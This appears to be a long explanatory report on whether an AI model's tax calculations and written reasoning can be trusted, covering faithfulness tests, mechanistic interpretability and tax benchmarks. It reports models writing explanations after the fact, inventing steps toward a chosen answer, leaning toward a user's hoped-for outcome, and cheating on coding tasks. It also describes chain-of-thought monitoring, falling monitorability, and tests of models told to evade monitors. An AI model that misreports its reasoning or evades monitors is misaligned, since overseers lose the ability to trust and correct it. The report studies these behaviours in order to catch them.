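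Jia and Mu's results on hard arithmetic also support this, because errors carried through most often where the model had the most trouble. But a long chain doesn't prove that the model needed the steps to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

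The accountant can test whether gpt-oss needed the written steps by making it answer the tax question without them and reading the probability it gives to $2,789. If that is 99%, the model didn't need the written calculation. A strong model may well give this result for a taxpayer with one wage and one deduction. The probability should be much lower for a return with rental income, depreciation and several credits, so the intermediate sums in that case deserve more trust as evidence of how the model reached the total.

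### Sums and reasons in a tax answer

Choosing a tax rule takes far fewer operations than applying it, so a model may need to write down its arithmetic but not its reason for choosing the rule. Suppose an unmarried taxpayer supports a child who lives with her. She says that she paid 60% of the cost of the home and that she hopes for a low tax bill. The model writes that she can file as head of household because she paid more than half the cost. It then subtracts the larger standard deduction for that status, $21,900, from her $39,799 in wages and calculates the tax on the remaining $17,899.

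If the accountant changes $17,899 and the final tax changes too, the subtraction was a cause of the final figure. Changing the sentence about filing status would probably also change the later sums, since they use the deduction for that status. But neither edit shows why the model chose head of household. It may have applied the rule about costs, or responded to her hope for a low bill and found the rule afterwards.

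*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Here the accountant would change 60% to 40% in the question, and the model should then answer that the taxpayer does not qualify for the status. She should also restore the 60% and delete the remark about a low bill, which should not affect the answer.

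Both comparisons need repeated runs. Suppose the model chooses head of household in 16 of 20 runs with the remark and 6 of 20 without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the remark probably influenced the choice. Any chain that cites only the 60% is then at best incomplete, though the model could still be right that she qualifies. This test uses only questions and answers, so it works on closed models too.

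### Monitorability and its recent decline

AI companies read chains of thought, mostly using other models, to catch misbehaviour, which is a more urgent use than explaining tax. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. These also include harmless properties, such as whether the model relied on a hint. Steps that include a false claim about a dream but show the sum are therefore still quite monitorable, although they are unfaithful in the strict sense.

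OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types. The first type changes the model's situation and tests whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the behaviour changed. The second uses problems with only a few possible solutions and tests whether the monitor can identify which one the model followed. The third tests whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and final answers alone, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor.

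OpenAI also found that a smaller model given more time to reason could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This takes more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Lanham and colleagues had also suggested in 2023 that people who need faithful reasoning might choose a less capable model. An accounting firm could therefore use the smallest model that gets its old returns right.

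Simpler measures use only the text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model rate legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). A justification written after the answer could still score perfectly, because neither rating involves changing a step to see whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) accordingly treats the link from computation to text and the link from text to monitor as separate, each with its own limits.

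In December 2025 OpenAI reported that two of its large training runs had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial". OpenAI bases its concern largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra better behaved than Sol overall. The finding is therefore little evidence about ordinary arithmetic, but it weakens the case for treating a chain of thought as a dependable record as models improve.

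The design of future models could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before writing each token and so can do more work between written steps. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning. Early evidence from small models is mixed. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), more loops made the reasoning harder to monitor on some tasks and made little difference on others.

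*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. OpenAI has released datasets and code for its own evaluations so that other developers can report comparable results, but some of the tests use private or restricted data.

### Testing a full chain and testing a summary

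Most of these experiments require the original steps and the ability to rerun the model from an edited copy of them. Closed providers return at most a summary of the steps, so their customers can run only some of the experiments.

| Test | Full chain that the user can edit and rerun | Summary from a closed provider |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint | Compare the answers and search every step for the hint | Compare the answers; if the hint is missing, either the model or the summariser may have left it out |
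| Alter or delete a step | Possible at any step | Not possible |
| Cut the steps short | Possible at any step | Only by lowering the reasoning effort or, for some models, turning reasoning off |
| Reverse the question | Compare answers and steps | Compare answers; the summaries may hide a change of argument |
| Change the fact that the model called decisive | Compare answers and steps | Compare answers |
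| Measure the answer's probability without any steps | Read it from the model's output | Estimate it from repeated runs, if reasoning can be off |

A customer might try to work around the restriction in the second row by pasting the visible working into a new message, changing $25,199 to $26,199 and asking for the final tax. Jia and Mu avoided this method because a new turn lets the model work the answer out again from the original question. A closed reasoning model could also redo the calculation in hidden steps before it replies. If the model still gives $2,789, the customer learns that it can recover from the error, but not whether it used the $25,199 the first time.

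OpenAI's comparison of monitors shows what is lost without the full chain of thought, but it doesn't measure how much a summary loses, because it compared full chains only with actions and answers. Asking the model afterwards is a weak substitute for the full chain. When OpenAI asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint, the replies alone helped monitors less than the new reasoning behind them, which customers can't see either.

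The accountant can run every test in the table on gpt-oss. If she finds that its answer of $2,789 depended on the subtraction, Claude Opus 5.5 could still have reached the same figure in a different way.

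## Tracing arithmetic inside the model

Changing a number in gpt-oss's written steps can show whether the final tax depends on that line, but not how the model subtracted $14,600 from $39,799 to get $25,199, because the line gives only the result. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a model's activations and weights to try to find out how it computes its output. Much of the detailed work on arithmetic comes from Anthropic, whose researchers can examine the activations and weights of Claude models that are closed to everyone else.

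### From activations to a testable explanation

The researcher starts by running the model on a prompt and recording its activations at every token and layer. Each feed-forward step contains thousands of neurons, units that each produce one number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single one, such as numbers ending in 6. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

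To get around this, researchers train a second network to express the same activations in units that are easier to label. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the type that Anthropic used, a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the model's activations at each layer and learns to reproduce the output of the feed-forward steps from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature is a pattern in the activations that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". Training minimises

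Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a),

where y is the true output of a feed-forward step, ŷ is the reconstruction, a is a feature's activation, d is the set of weights through which that feature affects the output, and λ and c are constants that the researcher chooses. The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction. The tanh term levels off at 1 for each feature, so it works roughly as a count of active features and pushes the network to use as few as possible.

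The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token. A person labels a feature by reading passages that activate it and looking for what they have in common.

The researcher then links the features in an attribution graph, which covers one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

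A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

which is the activation of s multiplied by the strength of its connection to t. The edges into a feature add up to its input, and the feature becomes active if the input passes a threshold. Suppose "the first number ends in 6" and "the second number ends in 9" each contribute 2 to a feature with a threshold of 3. That feature is active only when both are present, so it can work as one entry in an addition table.

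The contributions add up this way only because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so software removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and researchers group similar ones by hand.

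The finished graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. Researchers test it by changing the proposed features in the original model and observing the effect. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph suggested that "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with "capital" to give "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

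If Claude had still answered "Austin" after the replacement, that would have been evidence against the Texas step, but not conclusive evidence, because the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that could have produced the answer by itself. The graph would also have been partly wrong if suppressing the Dallas features had greatly weakened the separate features for naming a capital.

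Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Anthropic's intervention method guarantees that certain effects in the early layers agree with the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the best evidence.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is unusually easy to study because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers ran the model on all of them and plotted which problems activated each feature. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular grid.

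Lindsey and colleagues then traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path in the graph estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for a sum near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 feed into a lookup feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together are enough to give the answer.

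Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the lookup feature. Each of the two numbers contributes separately to a feature's input. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same four contributions as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two pairs have the same total. A feature is active when its input is above zero. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The network first needs features for narrower combinations, which later features can combine.

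To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activation of one group of features at a time:

| Features suppressed | Expected from the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | Last digit changes, size stays about the same | 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | Last digit changes, size stays about the same | 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | Size estimate weakens, last-digit path unaffected | As expected |
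| Lookup for 6 + 9 | Last digit becomes uncertain | Probability spread over a range of about 5 |

The results support the separation between size and last digit, but the graph did not predict what the model would do with a digit missing. Suppressing the 6 gave 98, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If it had used the 6 twice when the 9 was suppressed, the answer would have been 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues mention this mismatch and warn against reading much into the exact digits.

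When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before. The model had estimated the size of the sum without carrying a 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding came from adjustments to the weights during training.

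Claude's description was partly right, since both methods use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Claude also gave the description after the answer, so it could not have influenced the sum. But if the taxpayer's model writes each digit and carry before its answer, the earlier digits can affect the later ones. A comment on the forum page *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a case that is more worrying for an accountant, in which Claude settled on the final number in a maths example and then found steps that led to it.

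The lookup feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that contains no visible addition. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model to predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped it for a feature that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in a column of business costs. In each case, the model must first recognise that it should add and decide which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues leave the question of how it does this to future work, and they name estimating tax information as one of the cases they cannot yet explain.

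### Rules of thumb and number dials

Studies of open-weight models have reached related conclusions by other methods. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues analysed individual neurons and proposed that models add using a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. Some neurons respond to the numbers in the question and others to the result, and their responses range from approximate to exact. Anthropic's graphs contain similar parts and also describe how those parts connect.

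Kantamneni and Tegmark separated the vectors that represent whole numbers into waves of different frequencies and found that a few frequencies stood out. They identified small parts of the activations that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. When they kept only those parts, the model could still do much of its addition. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the model no longer had the rest of the number's representation.

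A remainder works like a position on a dial. On a dial with T positions, the number n sits at an angle of 2πn/T, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. On a dial with ten positions, 36 sits at 6, and adding 59 moves it to 5. On a dial with 100 positions, the same sum ends at 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model uses a "Clock" method, which does this on several dials and combines the results.

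The dials describe how a model may represent numbers, and the heuristics describe the steps that use them, so both accounts can be true of the same model. The dials are probably incomplete, because Ameisen and colleagues found important features for results that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which a repeating pattern can't describe. They also found the same general structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a much smaller research model with 18 layers. Several methods support the same conclusion, so it is reasonable to think that many language models add small numbers by combining rough and exact calculations. The evidence is weaker that a particular model did so for a particular line of a tax return.

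### Reading intermediate results

In a tax calculation, most sums are used in another step. Claude 3.5 Haiku solves a simpler problem of this kind when it completes (4 + 5) × 3 with 27. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the features for 4 + 5 normally push the model towards saying "9". When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also activate features that use the 9 in the next step.

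In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a quicker way to look for such intermediate results, the Jacobian lens. It uses the running vector that every layer reads and adds to at each token position. With h for that vector, the researchers measure how a small change at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at the same position and later ones:

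J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

Averaging over a thousand prompts makes the result reflect what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output. Multiplying a new activation by J(ℓ) and converting the result into token scores in the usual way gives a ranked list of words. The list can include words that the model stores for later use but never writes.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. At the last token of the question, 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers. 42 replaced it after roughly another 8% of the layers, and 49 reached the top only near the end. To check the order, the researchers replaced activations at different depths and found that the same depths mattered for the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a similar result when they told it to work out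 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens listed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", none of which appeared in the sentence.

When a model gives only the final tax, an accountant probably couldn't find $25,199 in the same way, because the lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token and a five-digit amount usually takes more than one. Gurnee and colleagues have a method for longer words and phrases, but they expect it needs improvement. The list also doesn't show how its entries relate. If 14,600 and 39,799 both appeared in some form, the accountant couldn't tell from the list whether the model was subtracting one from the other or merely reading them.

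Finding a number on the list also doesn't prove that the model used it. The researchers tested this by swapping one concept for another. In a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 two-step factual questions in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a separate test of countries, months, animals and number words, they worked in 76 of 192 trials, and number words were among the failures. The model may handle small numbers in some other part of its activations, or the direction the lens finds for them may be slightly off.

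Number swaps do change the model's output in some tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the length of a line of text, it answered 46. After the researchers replaced every count in the forties with the matching count in the sixties, it answered 65. When the model instead had to continue the text with correct line breaks, the same swap made no difference, so it could use the length without relying on the part of its activations that the lens reads.

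Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its title from this distinction. It compares the readable part of the activations with the small share of human brain activity that people can describe and deliberately control. In the paper's measurements, the readable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. If a model adds small numbers as automatically as it breaks lines, the lens could miss the addition entirely.

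The paper also offers evidence on whether models use the steps they write. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, excluding those for words the model was about to say. On the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, this hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much more when it answered directly than when it wrote out its steps. They interpret this as the model using its written steps to store results it would otherwise have to hold internally. That fits METR's argument that long calculations force a model to write things down, though it doesn't prove any particular written step was faithful.

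### What the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes and say their examples are a biased sample. Suppose a simple tax calculation has four steps, each with a 25% chance of producing a useful graph. If those chances were independent, all four graphs would be useful about 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴). Similar steps would probably succeed or fail together, so the true figure could be much higher. But a tax return with dozens of linked lines has many more places where the explanation could fail.

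Every graph leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, so it missed roughly a fifth of the signal. The researchers add the missing part to the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explanation of their own. When they gave Claude a malware request written in scrambled capitalization, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. A tax form pasted in with broken formatting might be similarly hard to trace.

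Adding the errors makes the reconstructed model give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may still compute that output differently. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over more layers. A graph is therefore more trustworthy for a link between neighbouring layers than for a long chain from the question to the answer.

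Because the method holds attention fixed, it can also leave out the most important part of a decision. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features marking B as correct, but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Similarly, if a taxpayer pasted in a table of standard deductions for each filing status, the graph might show that $14,600 came from the table without showing why the model selected that row.

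Labels are another source of error. Even for addition, where the researchers could check every possible sum, they at first labelled the lookup feature for 6 + 9 as a general feature for sums ending in 5. They point out that labelling must be harder for subjects with less definite answers. A feature that an analyst labels "head of household" might respond to single parents, or to any discussion of family finances.

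Ameisen and colleagues say this takes considerable time and effort. Each graph explains one output token, so fully covering a written calculation of 300 tokens would take 300 graphs. If an analyst could finish one an hour, that would take seven and a half working weeks. Tracing only the digits in dispute would save most of that time, but the analyst would then have to assume that the rest of the working was sound.

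### What outsiders can do with open weights

The accountant's engineer can record and change gpt-oss's activations on her own computer, or use shared research hosting for a model it supports. To build an attribution graph, she also needs a dictionary of features for that exact model. If nobody has published a suitable one, she has to train it. Ameisen and colleagues explain how to train one and how they simplify the graphs, estimate the costs for open-weight models, and share the code for their graph viewer. Training a cross-layer transcoder, which is one kind of feature dictionary, can be expensive, but she can reuse it for any number of questions.

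She could save money by training a separate, simpler transcoder for each layer, or by using the model's own neurons, but the explanations would probably be less complete. On one example prompt, a score for how fully the features explained the output was 0.61 with Anthropic's cross-layer method and 0.37 with separate transcoders. Separate transcoders also tend to produce longer chains, so an analyst has more links to interpret and more chances to fail to follow the computation.

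The Jacobian lens needs much less computation. Once someone has calculated its matrices for a model, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the matrices from 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, but in their tests as few as ten samples were enough to beat two older lenses. They have released their code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version for open-weight models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The original experiments mostly used large commercial models, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller ones have as rich a set of readable concepts. The engineer should therefore test the lens on sums with known intermediate results before relying on it for a tax question.

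A customer of a closed model can't use any of these methods, because they all need the activations or the weights. Anthropic could trace a Claude Opus 5.5 answer and give the graph to the taxpayer's auditor, but the auditor couldn't rerun the interventions or try a different set of features. The auditor could run the same tests on gpt-oss, which has open weights, but the results would explain only how gpt-oss works.

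### Use as audit evidence

These methods are not ready to serve as audit evidence for a tax figure. An auditor would need to know how often a method gives a wrong explanation, and nobody has measured that for tax calculations. Two analysts could also choose different features, labels and groups for the same run. An auditor who saw only the finished diagram could not tell how much those choices affected it.

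The researchers make modest claims for their tools. In a medical example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and found features for preeclampsia, which the question never named. When they suppressed those features, Claude stopped asking about a symptom of preeclampsia and asked about one that would suggest a different illness. They still warn that interpretability tools are not good enough to justify trusting medical answers without a human expert. Gurnee and colleagues describe their lens as a useful addition to auditing but not sufficient for monitoring a model, because a well-practised behaviour might never appear in it.

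The medical example suggests a narrower use. Suppose an auditor suspects that gpt-oss chose head of household because the taxpayer hoped for a low bill. An engineer could write down in advance which features should matter, suppress them in the saved run and report whether the filing status changed. A clear change would be evidence about that run, and another engineer with the same files could repeat the test. If the status stayed the same, the suspicion might be wrong, or the engineer might have missed some of the relevant features. Deleting the taxpayer's remark and asking again would take far less work, so the internal test would be worth doing mainly when rewording the question left the cause unclear.

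Even a complete and accurate graph would explain only why the model wrote $2,789, not whether that is the correct tax.

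## Checking a tax calculation line by line

An accountant checks whether $2,789 is the correct tax by comparing each line of the model's working with the official forms, instructions and tables for that tax year. Recalculating the sums is not enough, because a model can get every sum right and still enter the wrong tax.

### A $3 error with correct arithmetic

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4 completed a 2024 return for a fictional taxpayer who files as head of household. The model correctly subtracted the $21,900 standard deduction from an income of $47,900 to get a taxable income of $26,000. It then taxed the first $16,550 at 10% and the remaining $9,450 at 12%, which comes to $1,655 + $1,134 = $2,789. The correct tax was $2,792.

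The model used the right rates and bracket, and a calculator gives the same total, but the model should not have calculated the tax. The instructions for Form 1040, the main US personal tax return, require anyone with a taxable income under $100,000 to look the tax up in the Tax Table. Most rows in the US tax agency's *Tax and Earned Income Credit Tables* (IRS, 2024) cover a $50 range of income, with a column for each filing status. An income of $26,000 falls in the row for at least $26,000 but less than $26,050, where the tax for a head of household is $2,792.

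That figure is the tax on $26,025, the midpoint of the row. Everyone in the row pays the same amount, so the two methods differ by

rate × (midpoint of the row − taxable income).

At $26,000 the difference is 12% × $25, or $3. That is the maximum in the 12% bracket, but in the 22% bracket the difference can reach $5.50. Near the top of a row, the rates give too much tax instead of too little, as they do for the single taxpayer in the accountant's record, who had wages of $39,799 and a taxable income of $25,199.

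| | Head of household, rates | Head of household, Tax Table | Single, rates | Single, Tax Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income used | $26,000 | $26,025 | $25,199 | $25,175 |
| Taxed at 10% | $16,550 | $16,550 | $11,600 | $11,600 |
| Taxed at 12% | $9,450 | $9,475 | $13,599 | $13,575 |
| Tax | $2,789 | $2,792 | $2,791.88 | $2,789 |

The same two figures appear in both cases, but which one is correct depends on the taxpayer. In the saved gpt-oss run, the model wrote that applying the tax rates to $25,199 gave $2,789. Those rates actually give $2,791.88, so the answer is correct but the written method doesn't produce it. If the accountant checked only the arithmetic, she would accept the wrong figure for the head of household and reject the right one for the single taxpayer.

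Thomson Reuters' *2026 Form 1040 Quick Tax Method* gives a shortcut to the table's answer. For taxable income under $100,000, preparers round to the nearest amount ending in $25 or $75, rounding up from an exact $50 or $100, before applying the formula. With the 2024 figures for a head of household, $26,000 becomes $26,025. Taxing all of it at 12% gives $3,123. The first $16,550 should be taxed at only 10%, so subtracting 2% of that amount, or $331, leaves $2,792.

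### How one wrong line spreads

Errors in other forms can be harder to see because they reach the main return as one number. One of the returns in *TaxCalcBench* belongs to an unmarried employee with health insurance from a government marketplace. The government paid part of her premiums in advance, and she uses Form 8962 to work out how much help she was entitled to. She had received $69 too much and had to pay it back.

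Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its highest thinking budget, tried to fill in Form 8962 and invented some of the lines. It put household income on line 1, household size on line 2, and income as a percentage of the federal poverty line on line 3. The draft form on OMB.report starts with family size, followed by the income figures, and has the federal poverty line on line 4 and the percentage on line 5.

The model also used the wrong poverty line. It divided an income of $28,125 by $15,060, the official 2024 figure for one person, and got 186.75%. The arithmetic is right, but Georgetown University's *Federal Poverty Level* shows that the 2023 figure, $14,580, applies to 2024 coverage, and HealthSource RI's *2024 Poverty Guidelines for the 48 Contiguous States* labels the $15,060 figure for use with 2025 taxes. The mistake is easy to make because the figure published for 2024 is not the one used for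 a 2024 return. The correct percentage was about 193%.

The percentage is the share of her income that the taxpayer should pay towards her premiums. If it is too low, her expected contribution will be too small and her credit too large, so the repayment will be too small. The repayment goes on line 1a of Schedule 2, a form for additional taxes, and from there to line 17 of Form 1040. The error carries into every later line that includes the repayment, down to the refund or balance due, even if the rest of the model's arithmetic is correct.

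A tax return with ten wrong lines may contain only one original mistake, with the other errors following from it. An accountant can tell them apart by recalculating each wrong line from the numbers the model used. If the line follows the right rule and the result matches the model's, the error came from an earlier line. Otherwise, the line contains a mistake of its own.

A mistake on one line does not always change the final tax. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4 had to report $1,222 of interest for a taxpayer who had paid a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early. It subtracted the penalty and reported $10 of taxable interest. The form requires the full $1,222 on the interest line and the penalty as a separate deduction on Schedule 1. Both methods reduce income by $1,212, so the tax can be the same if the model doesn't deduct the penalty twice, but the interest line would still not match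 the amount the bank reported to the IRS.

Errors have more chances to build up in longer calculations. *Realm*, a benchmark from micro1, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, checks individual entries in complete tax returns. In runs from April 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 passed about 50% of the checks on amounts copied from documents, 40% on intermediate totals and 23% on final values such as tax and refunds. These models are no longer the newest, but the pattern is what one would expect if some errors at each stage carried over to the next.

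### What TaxCalcBench measured in 2025

Column Tax, which builds a tax engine, took the 51 returns in its benchmark *TaxCalcBench* from the engine's own tests. The returns are invented, fairly simple and federal only. The company gave each model all the necessary information in an organised form and asked it to complete the return without other software. Each model attempted every return four times at each of five thinking settings, for 204 runs per setting.

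A program then compared the most important lines of Form 1040 with the engine's output. Under strict scoring, a return passed only if all those lines matched exactly. Lenient scoring allowed each line to differ by up to $5. The table gives each model's best scores from July 2025.

| Model | Returns correct, strict | Returns correct, lenient | Lines correct, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.35% | 51.96% | 81.22% |
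| Claude Opus 4 | 27.45% | 42.65% | 78.30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.98% | 41.18% | 77.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.04% | 38.24% | 77.40% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81.22% of lines right but completed fewer than a third of tax returns correctly. The two scores come from different thinking settings, but each varies little between settings. If a return had 20 scored lines and errors were independent, only about 1.6% of returns would be fully correct. The actual share was far higher, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the returns. This could happen if one early mistake made several later lines wrong.

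The $5 allowance raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 66 correct runs to 106. Bock and colleagues attribute much of this gap to models that used rates instead of the Tax Table, as in the $26,000 example. The IRS gives taxpayers no such allowance, so strict scoring is the right test for a finished return. The lenient score also helps in deciding how to fix a model, because one that always uses rates instead of the table needs a different fix from one that misunderstands a credit.

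These scores are out of date, because newer models have replaced all four and most people who use a model for tax today give it some access to tools or documents. An earlier study, *Performance of LLMs on VITA test* (Gogani-Khiabani, Trivedi and Chyi, 2025), used the IRS's certification tests for volunteer tax preparers. Its best model, GPT-4, correctly answered only 22 of 45 open-ended calculation questions, counting reworded versions of the same questions.

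### TaxLab and its rule traces

The best evidence on current models comes from *TaxLab*, a benchmark of 55 invented cases for tax year 2025 from DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University. The model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools. It receives some of the facts, a collection of IRS guidance, and an empty workbook containing the tax forms, and has 30 minutes to complete the return.

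DAPLab holds back other facts, which the agent can get only by asking a simulated taxpayer. The taxpayer answers only the exact question asked. For example, if the agent doesn't ask whether a child lived with the taxpayer all year, it has to guess or leave the matter out. This is closer to an accountant's work than *TaxCalcBench*, in which the model had every fact from the start.

To produce the correct returns, the lab wrote 3,142 rules covering 63 tax issues. Each rule fills in one field on one form. It lists the facts and other fields it needs, when it applies, the calculation and the official source. A certified public accountant checked every rule against its source and reviewed all 55 cases. When the system runs the rules on a case, it produces the finished return and a trace that records the path from the taxpayer's facts to each field.

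The deduction for medical expenses shows how such a trace can help locate an error. Taxpayers who itemise can deduct medical expenses above 7.5% of their adjusted gross income. For a taxpayer with an adjusted gross income of $60,000 and medical expenses of $7,000, the threshold is $4,500 and the deduction is $2,500. An agent that used the 10% threshold from some earlier years would calculate a threshold of $6,000 and a deduction of $1,000, and would report too much taxable income and tax.

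An auditor who compared the two returns would see several wrong fields. She could trace the final tax back through taxable income, total deductions and the medical deduction to the threshold. The threshold is wrong, but the only field it depends on, the income of $60,000, is right, so the error starts at the threshold. The rule attached to that field gives the 7.5% rate and cites section 213(a) of the tax code, where she can confirm it.

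The trace records how the rule system reached the correct figure, so it can't show why the model used 10%. But it narrows the search to one line and one rule, which is often enough for an accountant to correct the return. Researchers can also count errors by tax issue. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average, so a firm using that model would know to check that deduction first.

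DAPLab scored nine models on three measures. Two of these use "anchor fields", which are important fields chosen by the CPA. Claude Opus 5.5 got every anchor field right in 64.0% of cases, the highest share of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 did best on individual anchor fields, with 91.9% correct, and on the final outcome of Form 1040, which it got right in 81.8% of cases. Access to the IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect cases by 7.3 percentage points.

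No model scored above 64.0% on perfect cases, so Fable 5.1 must have reached the right final outcome with one or more wrong anchor fields in at least 17.8% of cases. Someone who checked only the refund would have passed all of these returns. A wrong line can still matter later, for instance if the taxpayer carries a loss forward to the next year.

These scores are much higher than the 2025 scores, even though the task looks harder, but the two benchmarks use different cases and scoring. With 55 cases, a score of 64% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so small gaps between models could be due to chance. The lab's paper is still under review, and outsiders can't check the rules and cases until the lab releases them.

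### Missing and contradictory facts

Even a correct calculation gives the wrong tax if the facts are wrong. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested what models do when a tax question contradicts itself. In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, and she and her husband Bob filed separately, which makes her tax $6,621. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the couple filed jointly, GPT-5 mini again gave $6,621 without pointing out the contradiction.

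The researchers tested the models on 108 contradictions about marital status, filing status and dependents, with an explicit option to give no answer. The four models that were accurate on ordinary cases used that option for at most 15% of the contradictory ones. For 63% to 76%, they gave an answer within 10% of their original one. When the researchers removed a necessary figure, such as the taxpayer's income, the same models almost never produced the original answer. The researchers suggest that a missing number stops the calculation, while a contradiction still leaves the model with something to use at every step.

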